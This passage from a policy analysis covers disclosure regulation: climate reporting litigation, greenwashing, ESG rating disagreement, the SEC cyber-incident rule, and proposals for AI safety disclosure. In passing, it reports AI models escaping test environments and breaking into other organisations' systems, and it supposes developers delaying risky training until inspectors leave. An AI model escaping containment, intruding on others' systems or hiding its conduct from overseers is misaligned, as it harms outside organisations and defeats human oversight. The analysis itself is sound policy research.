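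The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups made a related argument against California's climate laws. Courts allow more regulation of commercial speech, which roughly means speech tied to a transaction, and the groups argued that emissions reports are not commercial speech. In its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025), the Chamber also argued that the state had shown no actual deception for the laws to correct.

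In a mixed ruling in November, the Ninth Circuit held that direct and purchased-energy emissions are facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors, so the state may require companies to report them if the requirement reasonably fits a substantial state interest. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the court's comparison of these figures to "product warnings in capital markets". The judges noted that no company had to accept blame for its emissions. They also credited studies showing that such reporting cuts emissions by 7% to 8%, which is in line with the research on Britain and the EPA programme. They rejected the argument that the state should have covered only listed companies.

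The requirement to report supply-chain emissions failed in court. The court reasoned that these emissions concern other people's conduct, so requiring companies to report them faces the strictest test, and that estimates based on industry averages aren't accurate enough to pass it. SB 261 failed for a different reason. According to Morrison Foerster, the court distinguished reporting past emissions from predicting future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and from judging how climate change should shape a company's strategy. It regarded such predictions and judgments as subjective opinions on a contested political subject. Most of what the TCFD had recommended, especially scenario analysis, falls into this category.

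California had argued that the surviving figures would prevent misleading claims by companies with a green image, but the court agreed with the business groups that the record didn't support this. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, calls the decision a partial victory for the business groups. The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court has yet to decide the merits or whether SB 253 can survive without its supply-chain provision. If the law can't, the requirement to report direct emissions could also be struck down.

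On this reasoning, a state could probably require even a private developer to report last year's safety spending, its safety headcount or the number of times its models escaped from tests. A required estimate of the chance of catastrophe looks much more like SB 261, because it is a prediction about a disputed subject. California would argue that a developer assessing its own model is describing the hazards of its own product. That distinction seems reasonable to me, but the court has not considered it, and the state would have no study showing that such estimates make disasters less likely. A legislature that wanted both would be wise to put the figures and the estimate in separate laws, so that a court striking down one would not endanger the other.

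## Greenwashing and disagreement among ESG ratings

Emissions fell after some governments made companies report them. But companies can also greenwash, which means making themselves look cleaner without polluting less. Much greenwashing happens in ESG (environmental, social and governance) reporting, which covers matters from emissions to lobbying. Rating firms turn these reports into scores for investors. By 2020, investors with more than $100 trillion in assets had promised to consider ESG information, so companies had good reason to want high scores. AI developers also have reputations for safety to protect, and the organisations that score their safety already disagree with one another.

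### Disclosing the easy categories

In the TCFD's voluntary climate framework, the governance and risk management categories mostly cover processes, such as which committee discusses climate risk. The other two categories, strategy and "metrics and targets," are more revealing, because a company has to say what it could lose and what it has promised to achieve.

Bingler, Kraus and Leippold (2022), in *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, checked whether companies disclosed more after publicly supporting the framework. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find climate information in company reports and sort it into the four categories. The training data included more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk and more than 300,000 general sentences from annual reports. They then ran the model on the annual reports of over 800 supporters across six years, using the years before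 the framework came out in 2017 as a baseline.

Between 2017 and 2020, climate disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points as a share of the reports, and most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Disclosure on strategy and on metrics and targets stayed low in every sector except energy and utilities. The TCFD had estimated a rise of 6 points by checking whether each company disclosed an item, a method that counts one vague sentence the same as a full page. Bingler and colleagues suspect that TCFD supporters mainly rearranged existing information under the framework's headings.

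The sample contained only supporters, so it can't show how they compared with non-supporters. Hejrani compared US supporters with other US companies over 12 years and found more positive results for the framework. Supporters disclosed significantly more after 2017 on governance, strategy and risk management, but not on metrics. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed large listed companies under its own climate reporting rules and found an overall improvement, but the most common gaps were still in the quantitative items.

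A follow-up by Bingler, Kraus and colleagues used ClimateBERT on 14,584 annual reports to separate specific commitments, which contain numbers, from vague ones, and calculated the percentage of each company's commitments that were vague. From 2010 to 2020, vague commitments grew by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Companies that supported the TCFD became vaguer, while those targeted by the investor campaign Climate Action 100+ became more specific.

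AI developers show signs of the same habit. Three of them told the Future of Life Institute the names of their safety teams but not how many people worked on them. But giving a number is not enough by itself. ClimateBERT would probably have classed OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power as specific, yet outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept the pledge.

### Selling a plant without cutting its pollution

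In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 deals from 2000 to 2020 in which companies sold US plants that release toxic chemicals. Plants must report these releases to the EPA every year, whoever owns them, so the researchers could follow each plant before and after its sale. They compared sold plants with unsold ones, including plants in the same industry and state.

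Pollution did not fall at the sold plants, and the new owners did no more than the old ones to reduce or treat waste. The buyers' and sellers' other plants did not get cleaner either. This is evidence against the most charitable explanation, that sellers kept the plants they could clean up and sold the rest.

Companies were about twice as likely as average to sell a polluting plant after bad publicity about their environmental record, but no more likely to sell other assets. The buyers faced less scrutiny. They were more often private, and ESG raters were less likely to cover them. Many were already suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners of the seller, so the seller could keep using the plant's output.

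After selling dirty plants, companies became about 12 percentage points more likely to mention environmental improvements on calls with investors, and their ESG ratings rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions, which is unsurprising because the EPA pursues a plant's current owner. Duchin and colleagues accept that pressure to sell could eventually lower the price of dirty plants and discourage companies from building them, though they found no sign of this.

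The trick works because a company usually reports only the emissions from what it owns or controls. Suppose a company's ten plants emit 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 40,000 of them from one old plant. If it sells that plant to a private supplier and keeps buying the output, its direct emissions fall by 40% but total emissions stay the same. Duchin and colleagues propose requiring companies to count supply-chain emissions too, which would put the 40,000 tonnes back in the company's report. But the Ninth Circuit has found California's version of that requirement likely unconstitutional, partly because the figures rest on rough estimates.

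### Moving risky AI work to a partner

A frontier developer could improve its reported safety figures by moving risky work elsewhere, though there is no well-documented case of this. Suppose a developer spends $12 billion a year on research, including $600 million, or 5%, on safety. It moves $4 billion of its riskiest training into a joint venture that it does not control and that raises its own money. The developer's research spending falls to $8 billion, so its safety share rises to 7.5%, even though the share across the two companies is still 5%.

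Moving the work to a wholly owned subsidiary would not keep it out of a developer's accounts, because a company must generally include the results of any business it controls. But a joint venture that the company does not control usually appears in its accounts as little more than a single line. California's law has a similar gap. It adds affiliates' revenue together to decide who counts as a large developer, but an independent partner with revenue below $500 million would escape most of the duties, even if it trained a frontier model.

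A developer's risk grade could improve in the same way. If its Risk Report covered only the models it trains itself, the report would leave out the joint venture's model, and the grade might go from "low" to "very low" even though that model was just as dangerous.

Partners can also create risk without anyone intending to hide it. For example, Anthropic's break-ins and missing biological-weapons filters both involved contractors. A rule that counted only incidents on a developer's own systems might have let Anthropic leave them out.

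The EPA's records revealed the plant sales because they track each plant regardless of who owns it. A safety rule could likewise track models, covering every frontier model that a developer trains, pays for or has the right to sell. That would require an official list of such models. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a start. A developer that can't vouch for a partner's precautions could at least report if the partner refused to describe them.

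### Why rating firms disagree

ESG ratings from different firms often conflict. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the scores that six rating firms gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. A company in the top tenth on one rater's list could be below average on another's. Credit ratings, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default, have a correlation of about 0.99 between firms.

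Berg and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources. Scope is which subjects a rater covers, measurement is how it scores each one, and weight is how much each counts towards the total. In this invented example, two raters score the same company out of 10:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | 8, based on staff turnover (weight 50%) | 4, based on court cases (weight 40%) |
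| Emissions | 6 (weight 50%) | 6 (weight 30%) |
| Lobbying | Not covered | 2 (weight 30%) |
| Overall rating | 7.0 | 4.0 |

If rater A also judged labour practices by court cases, its rating would drop to 5.0, so measurement explains 2 of the 3 points between them. If it then covered lobbying at a weight of 30% and split the rest equally, its rating would drop to 4.1, so scope explains 0.9. Rater B's extra weight on labour practices explains the last 0.1. (The split depends slightly on the order of the steps.)

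To do this for real ratings, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and estimated the weight each rater gave each category. On average, measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%. Agreeing on weights would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement if raters kept measuring the categories differently.

Raters disagreed on some plain facts. The correlation between them was 0.59 on whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a rater that scored a company well on one subject tended to score it well on others. This may be because analysts specialise in companies rather than subjects, or because some raters give a low score when a company leaves a question unanswered, however well it performs.

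### When disagreement is reasonable

Some of the disagreement among raters is defensible, because an investor who cares most about workers should want different ratings from one who cares most about the climate. Differences in scope and weight can therefore reflect differences of judgement. Berg and colleagues accept this and object mainly to differences in measurement, because two raters looking at the same facts should record them the same way.

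Disagreement will also last longer for ESG ratings than for credit ratings. Berg (2025), a later summary, points out that ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, whereas a credit rater can find out it was wrong by seeing whether the borrower defaults. Ratings of catastrophic AI risk would be no easier to check than ESG ratings.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves because this would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage anyone from improving it. They argue that the noisy scores still contain some information, especially about share returns. China's research tax break supports the worry about manipulation, since companies there targeted a single official number. Several competing scores are harder to target, but they let a company advertise whichever is most favourable.

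### The DWS case

Regulators have punished some greenwashing, usually when a company's claims contradicted its own rules. One example is DWS, Deutsche Bank's asset management business. According to the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), DWS's US arm marketed itself as an ESG leader that followed specific policies, but failed to carry out parts of them from August 2018 to late 2021. It paid $19 million over the ESG claims without admitting or denying the findings.

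German prosecutors fined DWS another €25 million in April 2025. Courthouse News' *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined $27 million for 'greenwashing'* (2025) quotes them as saying that public statements "must not go beyond what can actually be implemented". DWS accepted the fine and admitted that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant".

The case began in 2021, when Desiree Fixler, DWS's former chief sustainability officer, alleged that the firm's annual report misrepresented how much of its money it invested using ESG criteria, according to ESG Today's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Fined $27 Million for Greenwashing*. Police raided the firm the following year, and its chief executive resigned. The pensions industry publication IPE reports that prosecutors had found signs that DWS considered ESG factors in only a minority of its investments, contrary to its funds' prospectuses.

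Regulators could bring similar cases over AI developers' published safety policies by comparing what a company did with what it wrote. But a firm with no ESG policy cannot break one, so this kind of enforcement can reward companies for promising less. It is also slow, because the German fine came more than six years after the conduct the SEC described began, and a frontier developer might release dozens of models in that time.

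### Scorecards of AI developers

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index to create "reputational pressure" by making developers' safety practices visible and comparable. This works best if different scorecards broadly agree. The table compares two editions of the index with SaferAI's 2025 scores for the same developers.

| Developer | SaferAI score, 2025 | Future of Life Institute rank, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute rank, July 2026 |
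|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2nd | 2nd |
| Meta | 22% | 6th | 4th |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 3rd | 3rd |
| xAI | 18% | 4th | 7th |

The December ranks come from Fortune (2025) and the July ranks from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). SaferAI and the institute both put Anthropic and OpenAI on top but disagreed about the rest. Among these five developers, the correlation between the two organisations' rankings was 0.7 in December and 0.9 in July. Both figures are higher than the ESG raters' 0.54, but with only five companies, two random rankings would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

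Differences in scope probably explain some of the gap. SaferAI judged only how companies identify and manage risk, whereas the institute covers six areas, including governance and current harms. Its July reviewers also flagged developers' growing military work as an emerging harm, but a rater who approves of that work would leave it out. According to Axios, Mistral, the French developer that came last, objected that the method penalises open models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can inspect such a model more easily, but its developer can't withdraw it or force users to keep its safeguards on, and reasonable people could weigh these facts differently.

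The scores are also based on very different criteria. An earlier scorecard from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic 82% for its safety policies. The Cambridge researchers checked the policies against a list of best practices, while SaferAI applied its own, stricter criteria, so SaferAI's 35% does not mean that the policies had become less than half as good. A newspaper could quote either score accurately, and readers would get opposite impressions depending on which one it chose.

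Missing information may matter more than either problem, since many developers ignored the institute's latest survey. To outsiders, a developer that tests its models carefully but doesn't report it can look the same as one that doesn't test them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

### What a narrow, audited figure would fix

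If developers had to publish one audited figure, under a shared definition, for their spending on research whose only purpose is safety, they could not substitute a description of their committees, as the TCFD's supporters could. Raters would all use the same number, which would remove the largest source of disagreement among ESG ratings, at least for that item. They would still disagree about scope, but whoever wrote the rule would have to decide once, in public, what counts as safety research.

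An audit would do little about work that a developer had moved to a partner, because the auditor checks the developer's accounts and the partner's costs are recorded in the partner's accounts. The disclosure rule itself would have to cover those costs.

Companies can also distort checks on their activities, as opposed to their yearly totals, by changing their behavior during the check. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) uses satellite data to examine how manufacturers listed in Shenzhen suppress pollution around investors' site visits. An AI developer that knew when inspectors were coming could similarly postpone its riskiest training until they had left. Inspectors would do better with year-round logs or unannounced visits.

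Berg and colleagues recommend that regulators standardise what companies disclose and leave raters free to interpret it. Under such a rule for AI, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute could still disagree about whether a developer that spends 5% of its research budget on safety deserves a C or a D, but both would know the figure, which neither does now.

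## The US cyber-incident rule and proposals to copy it for AI

Investors who relied on an annual safety figure would not learn of an accident until months after it happened. The SEC had a similar problem with hacking, and in 2023 it required listed companies to report serious cyberattacks within days. The rule led to more reports, but many contained little detail. The main US proposals for AI disclosure copy this rule, but the SEC has so far declined to write an equivalent.

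### What the rule requires

The SEC (2023) adopted the rule in July 2023, and most companies had to follow it from that December. Once a company decides that a cyber incident is material, it must file a current report, generally within four business days, under a new heading, Item 1.05. The report describes the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effects on the company. In each annual report, the company must also explain how it manages cyber risk, how the board oversees that work, and what expertise its managers have.

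A company can delay the current report if the US Attorney General decides that immediate disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. AT&T used this exception in 2024, after hackers copied the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. An AI rule would need a similar exception, because a detailed account of how someone got past a model's biological-weapons filters could help others do the same.

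The four days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, which may come long after the attack. The SEC does not allow companies to drag out the decision. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk* lists tactics the SEC considers unreasonable, such as postponing a board committee's meeting past the time it normally takes to convene, or rewriting internal procedures to extend the deadlines. But outsiders rarely know when a company discovered an attack or what its managers discussed afterwards. State AI laws partly avoid this problem because their deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident.

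### More filings, but little detail

Companies disclosed 60% more incidents after the rule took effect, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025). The article cites the law firm Paul Hastings, which counted 75 disclosures from 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024.

Many companies cautiously used Item 1.05 to report incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report such incidents instead under Item 8.01, a voluntary heading for other events. According to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), six companies disclosed cyber incidents under Item 8.01 in 2024 before the official's statement, and 28 did so after it.

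Only 26 companies had used Item 1.05, the heading for material cyber incidents, by the end of 2024. That is roughly one for every 220 annual reports filed in the rule's first few months. Seven of the companies identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so in an amendment. The other 17 did not identify one.

A company may know little about a cyberattack after a few days. In February 2024, UnitedHealth reported that a suspected state-backed hacker had entered the systems of Change Healthcare, its payments subsidiary, and that it had not determined that the incident was likely to have a material financial effect. The attackers turned out to be a criminal gang, and the attack cost the company about $3 billion that year. Investors still learned quickly that something serious had happened, which is probably the most a four-day deadline can achieve.

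According to Axios' *SEC disclosure rules baffle companies, one year later* (2024), a BreachRx review of 71 cyber filings found that 52% contained only vague boilerplate. BreachRx sells incident-response software, so it has a commercial interest in finding that companies handle incidents badly, but Paul Hastings also found the details limited. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) is more positive, reporting that recent filings, particularly those under Item 1.05, said more about the systems and data affected.

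Companies have also reported most cyber incidents outside the separate heading, Item 1.05, so an investor who searched only there would miss them. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used a language model to label 292,984 current reports by their content. The model found 309 that described cyber incidents, of which only 48 were under Item 1.05. Some of the 309 predate the rule, but even after it took effect, companies reported about two-thirds of incidents under other headings. The counts are approximate, because a stronger model judged only 73% of all the labels correct.

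NACD, an association of company directors, found that 80% of the annual sections had fewer than 900 words. Earlier experience suggests that many are also uninformative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. The link weakened after SEC staff issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warning regardless of their exposure. Guidance on AI risk could likewise make AI developers' warnings less informative than they are now.

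Strauss and colleagues think the rule has worked. They argue that disclosures have become much more timely and comparable, that companies seem to be spending more on cybersecurity, and that firms adapted easily because they had followed the guidance for years. Comparability has probably improved, since companies now answer the same questions in their annual sections. Timeliness is harder to establish. National Law Review's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) notes that companies must amend a report within four business days of learning more, but don't say when they learned it, so outsiders can't tell whether they met the deadline.

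### SolarWinds and the limits of enforcement

The SEC's best-known cyber case concerned events from before the rule. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia hid malicious code in an update to software made by SolarWinds and used it to enter the networks of federal agencies and large businesses. The attack became public in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security.

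A judge threw out most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds in July 2024. Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* reports that the court found some of the company's statements before the attack too vague to count as fraud, and its first current reports about the attack not misleading. The court also held that the law on internal accounting controls does not cover cybersecurity. The surviving fraud claim concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which the SEC said described practices SolarWinds did not follow.

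The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. In November the SEC permanently dropped the rest of the case and, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), asked only for a waiver of claims against the government. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC says the dismissal does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

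A developer's published safety policy is much like that Security Statement, so a specific false statement in one could lead to a similar fraud claim. But the case ended before a trial, so it offers limited guidance. The ruling on accounting controls would probably also stop the SEC from using that law against a developer that had weak safety practices but made no false statements about them.

The SEC had more success with companies that described a known breach as a possibility. In October 2024 Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast paid about $7 million between them to settle charges over how they described the effects of the SolarWinds attack on their systems. Unisys had called its cyber risks hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. The SEC does not appear to have punished any company for a late or missing report under Item 1.05.

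In April 2026, five trade associations, most of them representing banks, asked the SEC to rescind both parts of the rule or narrow them sharply, according to freewritings.law, a legal blog. They argue that the annual section gives cyber risk more prominence than any other risk. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same relief for foreign companies. Critics have also worried that criminals could exploit the disclosure deadline. In November 2023, a month before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang reported its victim, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack. By late 2026 the SEC had apparently not proposed to repeal the rule.

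### The proposals for AI

In their October 2025 brief for the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, Strauss and colleagues propose copying the cyber rule in stages. SEC staff would first issue guidance on which AI events and risks are material. The SEC would then add an item for AI incidents to current reports and a standing section to annual reports on how the company uses AI, who oversees it, what could go wrong, and which outside suppliers it depends on. Companies would label the main facts in a machine-readable format so analysts could compare them.

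To show the gap they want to fill, they collected 7,856 current reports that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about business deals, such as licensing a model or renting computing power, and about financial results. A small language model sorted the filings with enough text by tone:

| Tone | Filings | Share of those sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4,952 | 67% |
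| Negative | 1,367 | 18% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15% |

Companies rarely mentioned safety measures or AI risks in these filings. They mostly reported AI's effects on their business under Item 8.01, the same voluntary heading they had used for cyber incidents. The largest technology companies made very few of these reports in almost three years: Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9.

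This shows that companies use current reports mainly for good news about AI. It doesn't show how much bad news they left out, because the researchers had no list of incidents to compare the filings with. Large companies may also file less because few events are big enough to matter to their investors. Strauss and colleagues expected few filings from large companies because these make up only 0.34% of the companies in the data. The researchers argue that an annual section would add more, because it would cover in detail these large companies, which have an outsized effect on the AI market.

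Their proposed item would cover an AI event only if it meaningfully affected the company's operations, customers, compliance or finances. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, a long outage, and the sudden loss of a supplier's model. Anthropic's rewritten safety policy might qualify, since the list also includes important changes to safety guardrails. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models probably would not, because they mainly affected other organisations. The cyber rule would not cover them either, because it defines an incident as a threat to the reporting company's own systems or data. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's escaped models, is private and has no duty to file.

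### The advisers' vote and the SEC's answer

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors but can't bind the agency, made a milder proposal in December 2025. It asked the SEC to issue guidance telling companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and on consumers. Crowell's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the committee was worried about the "lack of consistency" in what companies disclose. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

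Jia, in *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, notes that the committee wanted to fit these disclosures into existing sections of company reports rather than add a new one for AI. That would make the guidance easier to issue. But the guidance would be of little use to someone interested in catastrophic risk, because the committee mainly had in mind ordinary companies that use AI, and a frontier developer could satisfy all three requests without mentioning its safety budget.

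Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected the idea on the day of the vote. He argued that existing rules already require companies to disclose material AI matters, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). In a 2026 speech, he said that "prescriptive mandates are not the answer to every emerging technology", as quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. Atkins warned that adding new items for each technology would overwhelm investors with information. The SEC's AI Task Force, set up in August 2025, works on AI tools for the agency's own staff, according to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026).

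The cyber record partly supports Atkins, since companies still wrote boilerplate under a dedicated heading. But relying on general rules can also mean a long wait for specific ones. SEC staff first issued cyber guidance in 2011, the commission issued its own in 2018, and the rule came five years later. Jia hoped that AI guidance would arrive before the first frontier developer's prospectus. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, apparently before any such guidance had been issued.

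### Whether runaway AI belongs in a filing

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that filings should treat AI as a commercial product whose harms come from companies chasing profit and market share, as when social media firms designed their feeds to keep people scrolling. They think filings should leave out the scenario in which a superintelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. They want disclosure to cover AI's effects on the business, which courts and boards already know how to judge.

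There is a good practical case for this, because an outage has a start time and a cost that investors can compare with what the company said. They can't check a warning about superintelligence that way, and such a warning may even work as advertising for a powerful product.

But the two stories are compatible. Competition is the main reason a developer might release a model before testing it properly, and Anthropic makes this connection in its prospectus when it warns that capabilities may advance faster than safety measures. Strauss and O'Reilly themselves want companies to report changes to safety guardrails, but an investor can't judge whether such a change matters without knowing what the guardrails are meant to prevent. The events of 2026 also weaken their position, because the idea of a model breaking out of its test environment and into another company's systems is now harder to dismiss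 as speculation than when they wrote.

Their position may also conflict with the materiality test, which could require a company that sells little besides AI models to mention the risk. Anthropic's lawyers evidently thought it safer to include a warning.

Allmendinger and colleagues provide the best evidence on what a test based on investors' interests leaves out. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and found 1,901 that involved a company with SEC filings both before and after the event. They used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' risk factors into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had disclosed the type that materialised. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

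Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentration of power. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the type of risk involved in its Gemini chatbot telling a student to die, but not the type involved in changes to Google's search engine that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

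These figures probably overstate how much companies disclosed, because a general sentence about AI errors was enough to count as a match. But companies may have left out many of the harms because those harms posed no financial risk, which the law allows. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

The results for catastrophic risk are mixed. The category that includes cyberattacks and weapons was among the best disclosed, so companies seem willing to name dangers that could hurt them as well as others. However, the study measured whether companies mentioned a type of risk, not whether they described how much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies should either have to report harm to others in its own right or be fined for it by public authorities, which would make it a financial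 risk. Few companies changed their behaviour because of a filing. In the examples the study gives, such as the driverless-car company Cruise's recall of 950 robotaxis, the pressure came from regulators, courts or the press.

### Developers that stay private

SEC forms cover only the developers that have to file them. In the incident databases, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no SEC-registered company, and OpenAI, which was not registered, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

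Large developers can stay private mainly because the registration requirement depends on how many shareholders they have, regardless of their size. For example, a developer with 1,500 holders of record would be below the limit of 2,000. If 30 of those holders were pooled vehicles with 50 investors each, counting the investors instead of the vehicles would bring the total to 2,970, and the developer would have to register. Strauss and colleagues want the law to count these investors, along with more of the employees who hold shares. They would also make companies report once they had privately raised a set amount, such as $1 billion over their lifetime, or had 250 shareholders.

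Moini would add triggers for registration such as a company's valuation, revenue or number of employees. A developer could register, and so publish audited accounts and risk factors, without listing on an exchange or selling shares to the public. The argument for this is that much of the economy now depends on a few models. When OpenAI's services failed for about 12 hours in June 2025, customer-service tools that other businesses had built on them failed too.

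State AI laws already use a revenue test of $500 million, but a revenue test could miss a well-funded laboratory with no sales. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion in 2025, before it had a product. A valuation test would cover it, though private valuations are easier to dispute than sales. A $1 billion fundraising threshold would also cover it, along with many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The SEC could probably change how it counts shareholders on its own, but tests based on revenue or valuation would need an act of Congress.

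### Shareholder proposals

Investors in a listed company can also ask for information themselves. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, a shareholder who has held as little as $2,000 of stock for three years can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, at the company's expense. The result is usually not binding, but directors who ignore a large vote risk opposition when they stand for re-election. Shareholders could use such a proposal to ask a company to disclose its annual safety spending, without any new law.

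Early proposals on AI asked for less than that. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the union federation that had supported mine safety disclosure, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and on their ethical guidelines for it. About 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix supported the proposals. Proposals on AI-generated misinformation got less than a fifth of the votes at Meta and Alphabet that year, but the founders of both companies control most of the votes. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority, through a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, so a proposal they opposed could get 49.9% at most.

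This route may soon close, because in September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. The proposal is part of what WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) calls sweeping changes to the voting rules. Without the rule, shareholders would have to rely on state law or pay to contact other investors, which most individuals could not afford, though a large pension fund could.

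### False claims about AI

Even without a special rule, the SEC can act against companies that lie about AI (known as AI-washing). In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle such charges. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their personal data in its machine-learning models. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company whose system takes orders at drive-through restaurants, for claiming that the system removed the need for human order-takers when most orders still needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by presenting contractors' work as the work of AI. Intelligize's *SEC Committee Push for AI Disclosures Sparks Regulatory Deja Vu* observes that this scrutiny continued after the change of administration.

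Private investors also sue. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of seven US securities class actions over AI claims in 2023, 14 in 2024, and 12 in 2025 by the time they wrote.

These SEC cases concern companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. The agency does not seem to have brought one over exaggerated safety, which would be possible but harder to prove. The SEC could check Delphia's claim against what the firm did with its data, but it would have very little to check if a developer had said only that its models were safe.

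## Five ways to write the disclosure, with a worked example

A developer that published figures about its safety work would give regulators and investors something to check. Lawmakers or the SEC could obtain such figures in five ways:

- fuller risk factors, in the section that prospectuses and annual reports already have
- a spending note, which would break out safety spending in the audited accounts under fixed categories
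- a reviewed risk statement, in which the developer would estimate its residual risk in the annual report and an outside body would comment on the estimate
- an incident item, a new heading in current reports for AI accidents
- a Public Risk Statement, a separate document about harm to other people, which Chakravorti proposes.

### Fuller risk factors

Fuller risk factors are the quickest option, because they would require only guidance from SEC staff. That guidance could ask developers to disclose which capability thresholds their models have crossed, which incidents have happened and what has changed since the last report. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst told investors to look for much the same things, and for signs that stronger safeguards might slow product releases.

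Developers have plenty of space to describe risks. Even SpaceX, which wrote far less than Anthropic, had 38 pages of risk factors in its prospectus, according to the Associated Press. But companies seldom use the space to report what has happened. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 845 incidents for which a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the event. In 45% of these cases the company left the passage unchanged, and in another 44% it changed the wording without adding anything about that risk. The new text named the technology, product or harm involved in only 23 cases.

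Large companies can also more easily excuse leaving risks out of their filings. Amazon's filings covered the relevant type of risk for only 8 of 150 incidents in which its AI systems injured workers or failed users. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident at a company that size does not matter enough to its investors.

Even a specific warning says little about precautions, as *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out in its study of the world's largest companies.

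### Three accounting routes to a spending figure

Developers could report safety spending in the notes to their accounts under either of two existing accounting rules, or publish a figure outside the accounts.

The most promising of these rules is ASU 2024-03, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, issued in November 2024. It requires listed companies to split expense lines such as research and development into types of cost. Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* explains how. A developer will have to show how much of its research expense was pay and how much was depreciation, including wear on any chips it owns. The rest goes into "other items", with a description in words.

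Rented computing power, one of a developer's largest costs, may well end up in that remainder. The rule gives lease costs their own row only if the company records all of them in one expense line. A developer that rents chips both to train models and to serve customers will normally record the rent in two lines.

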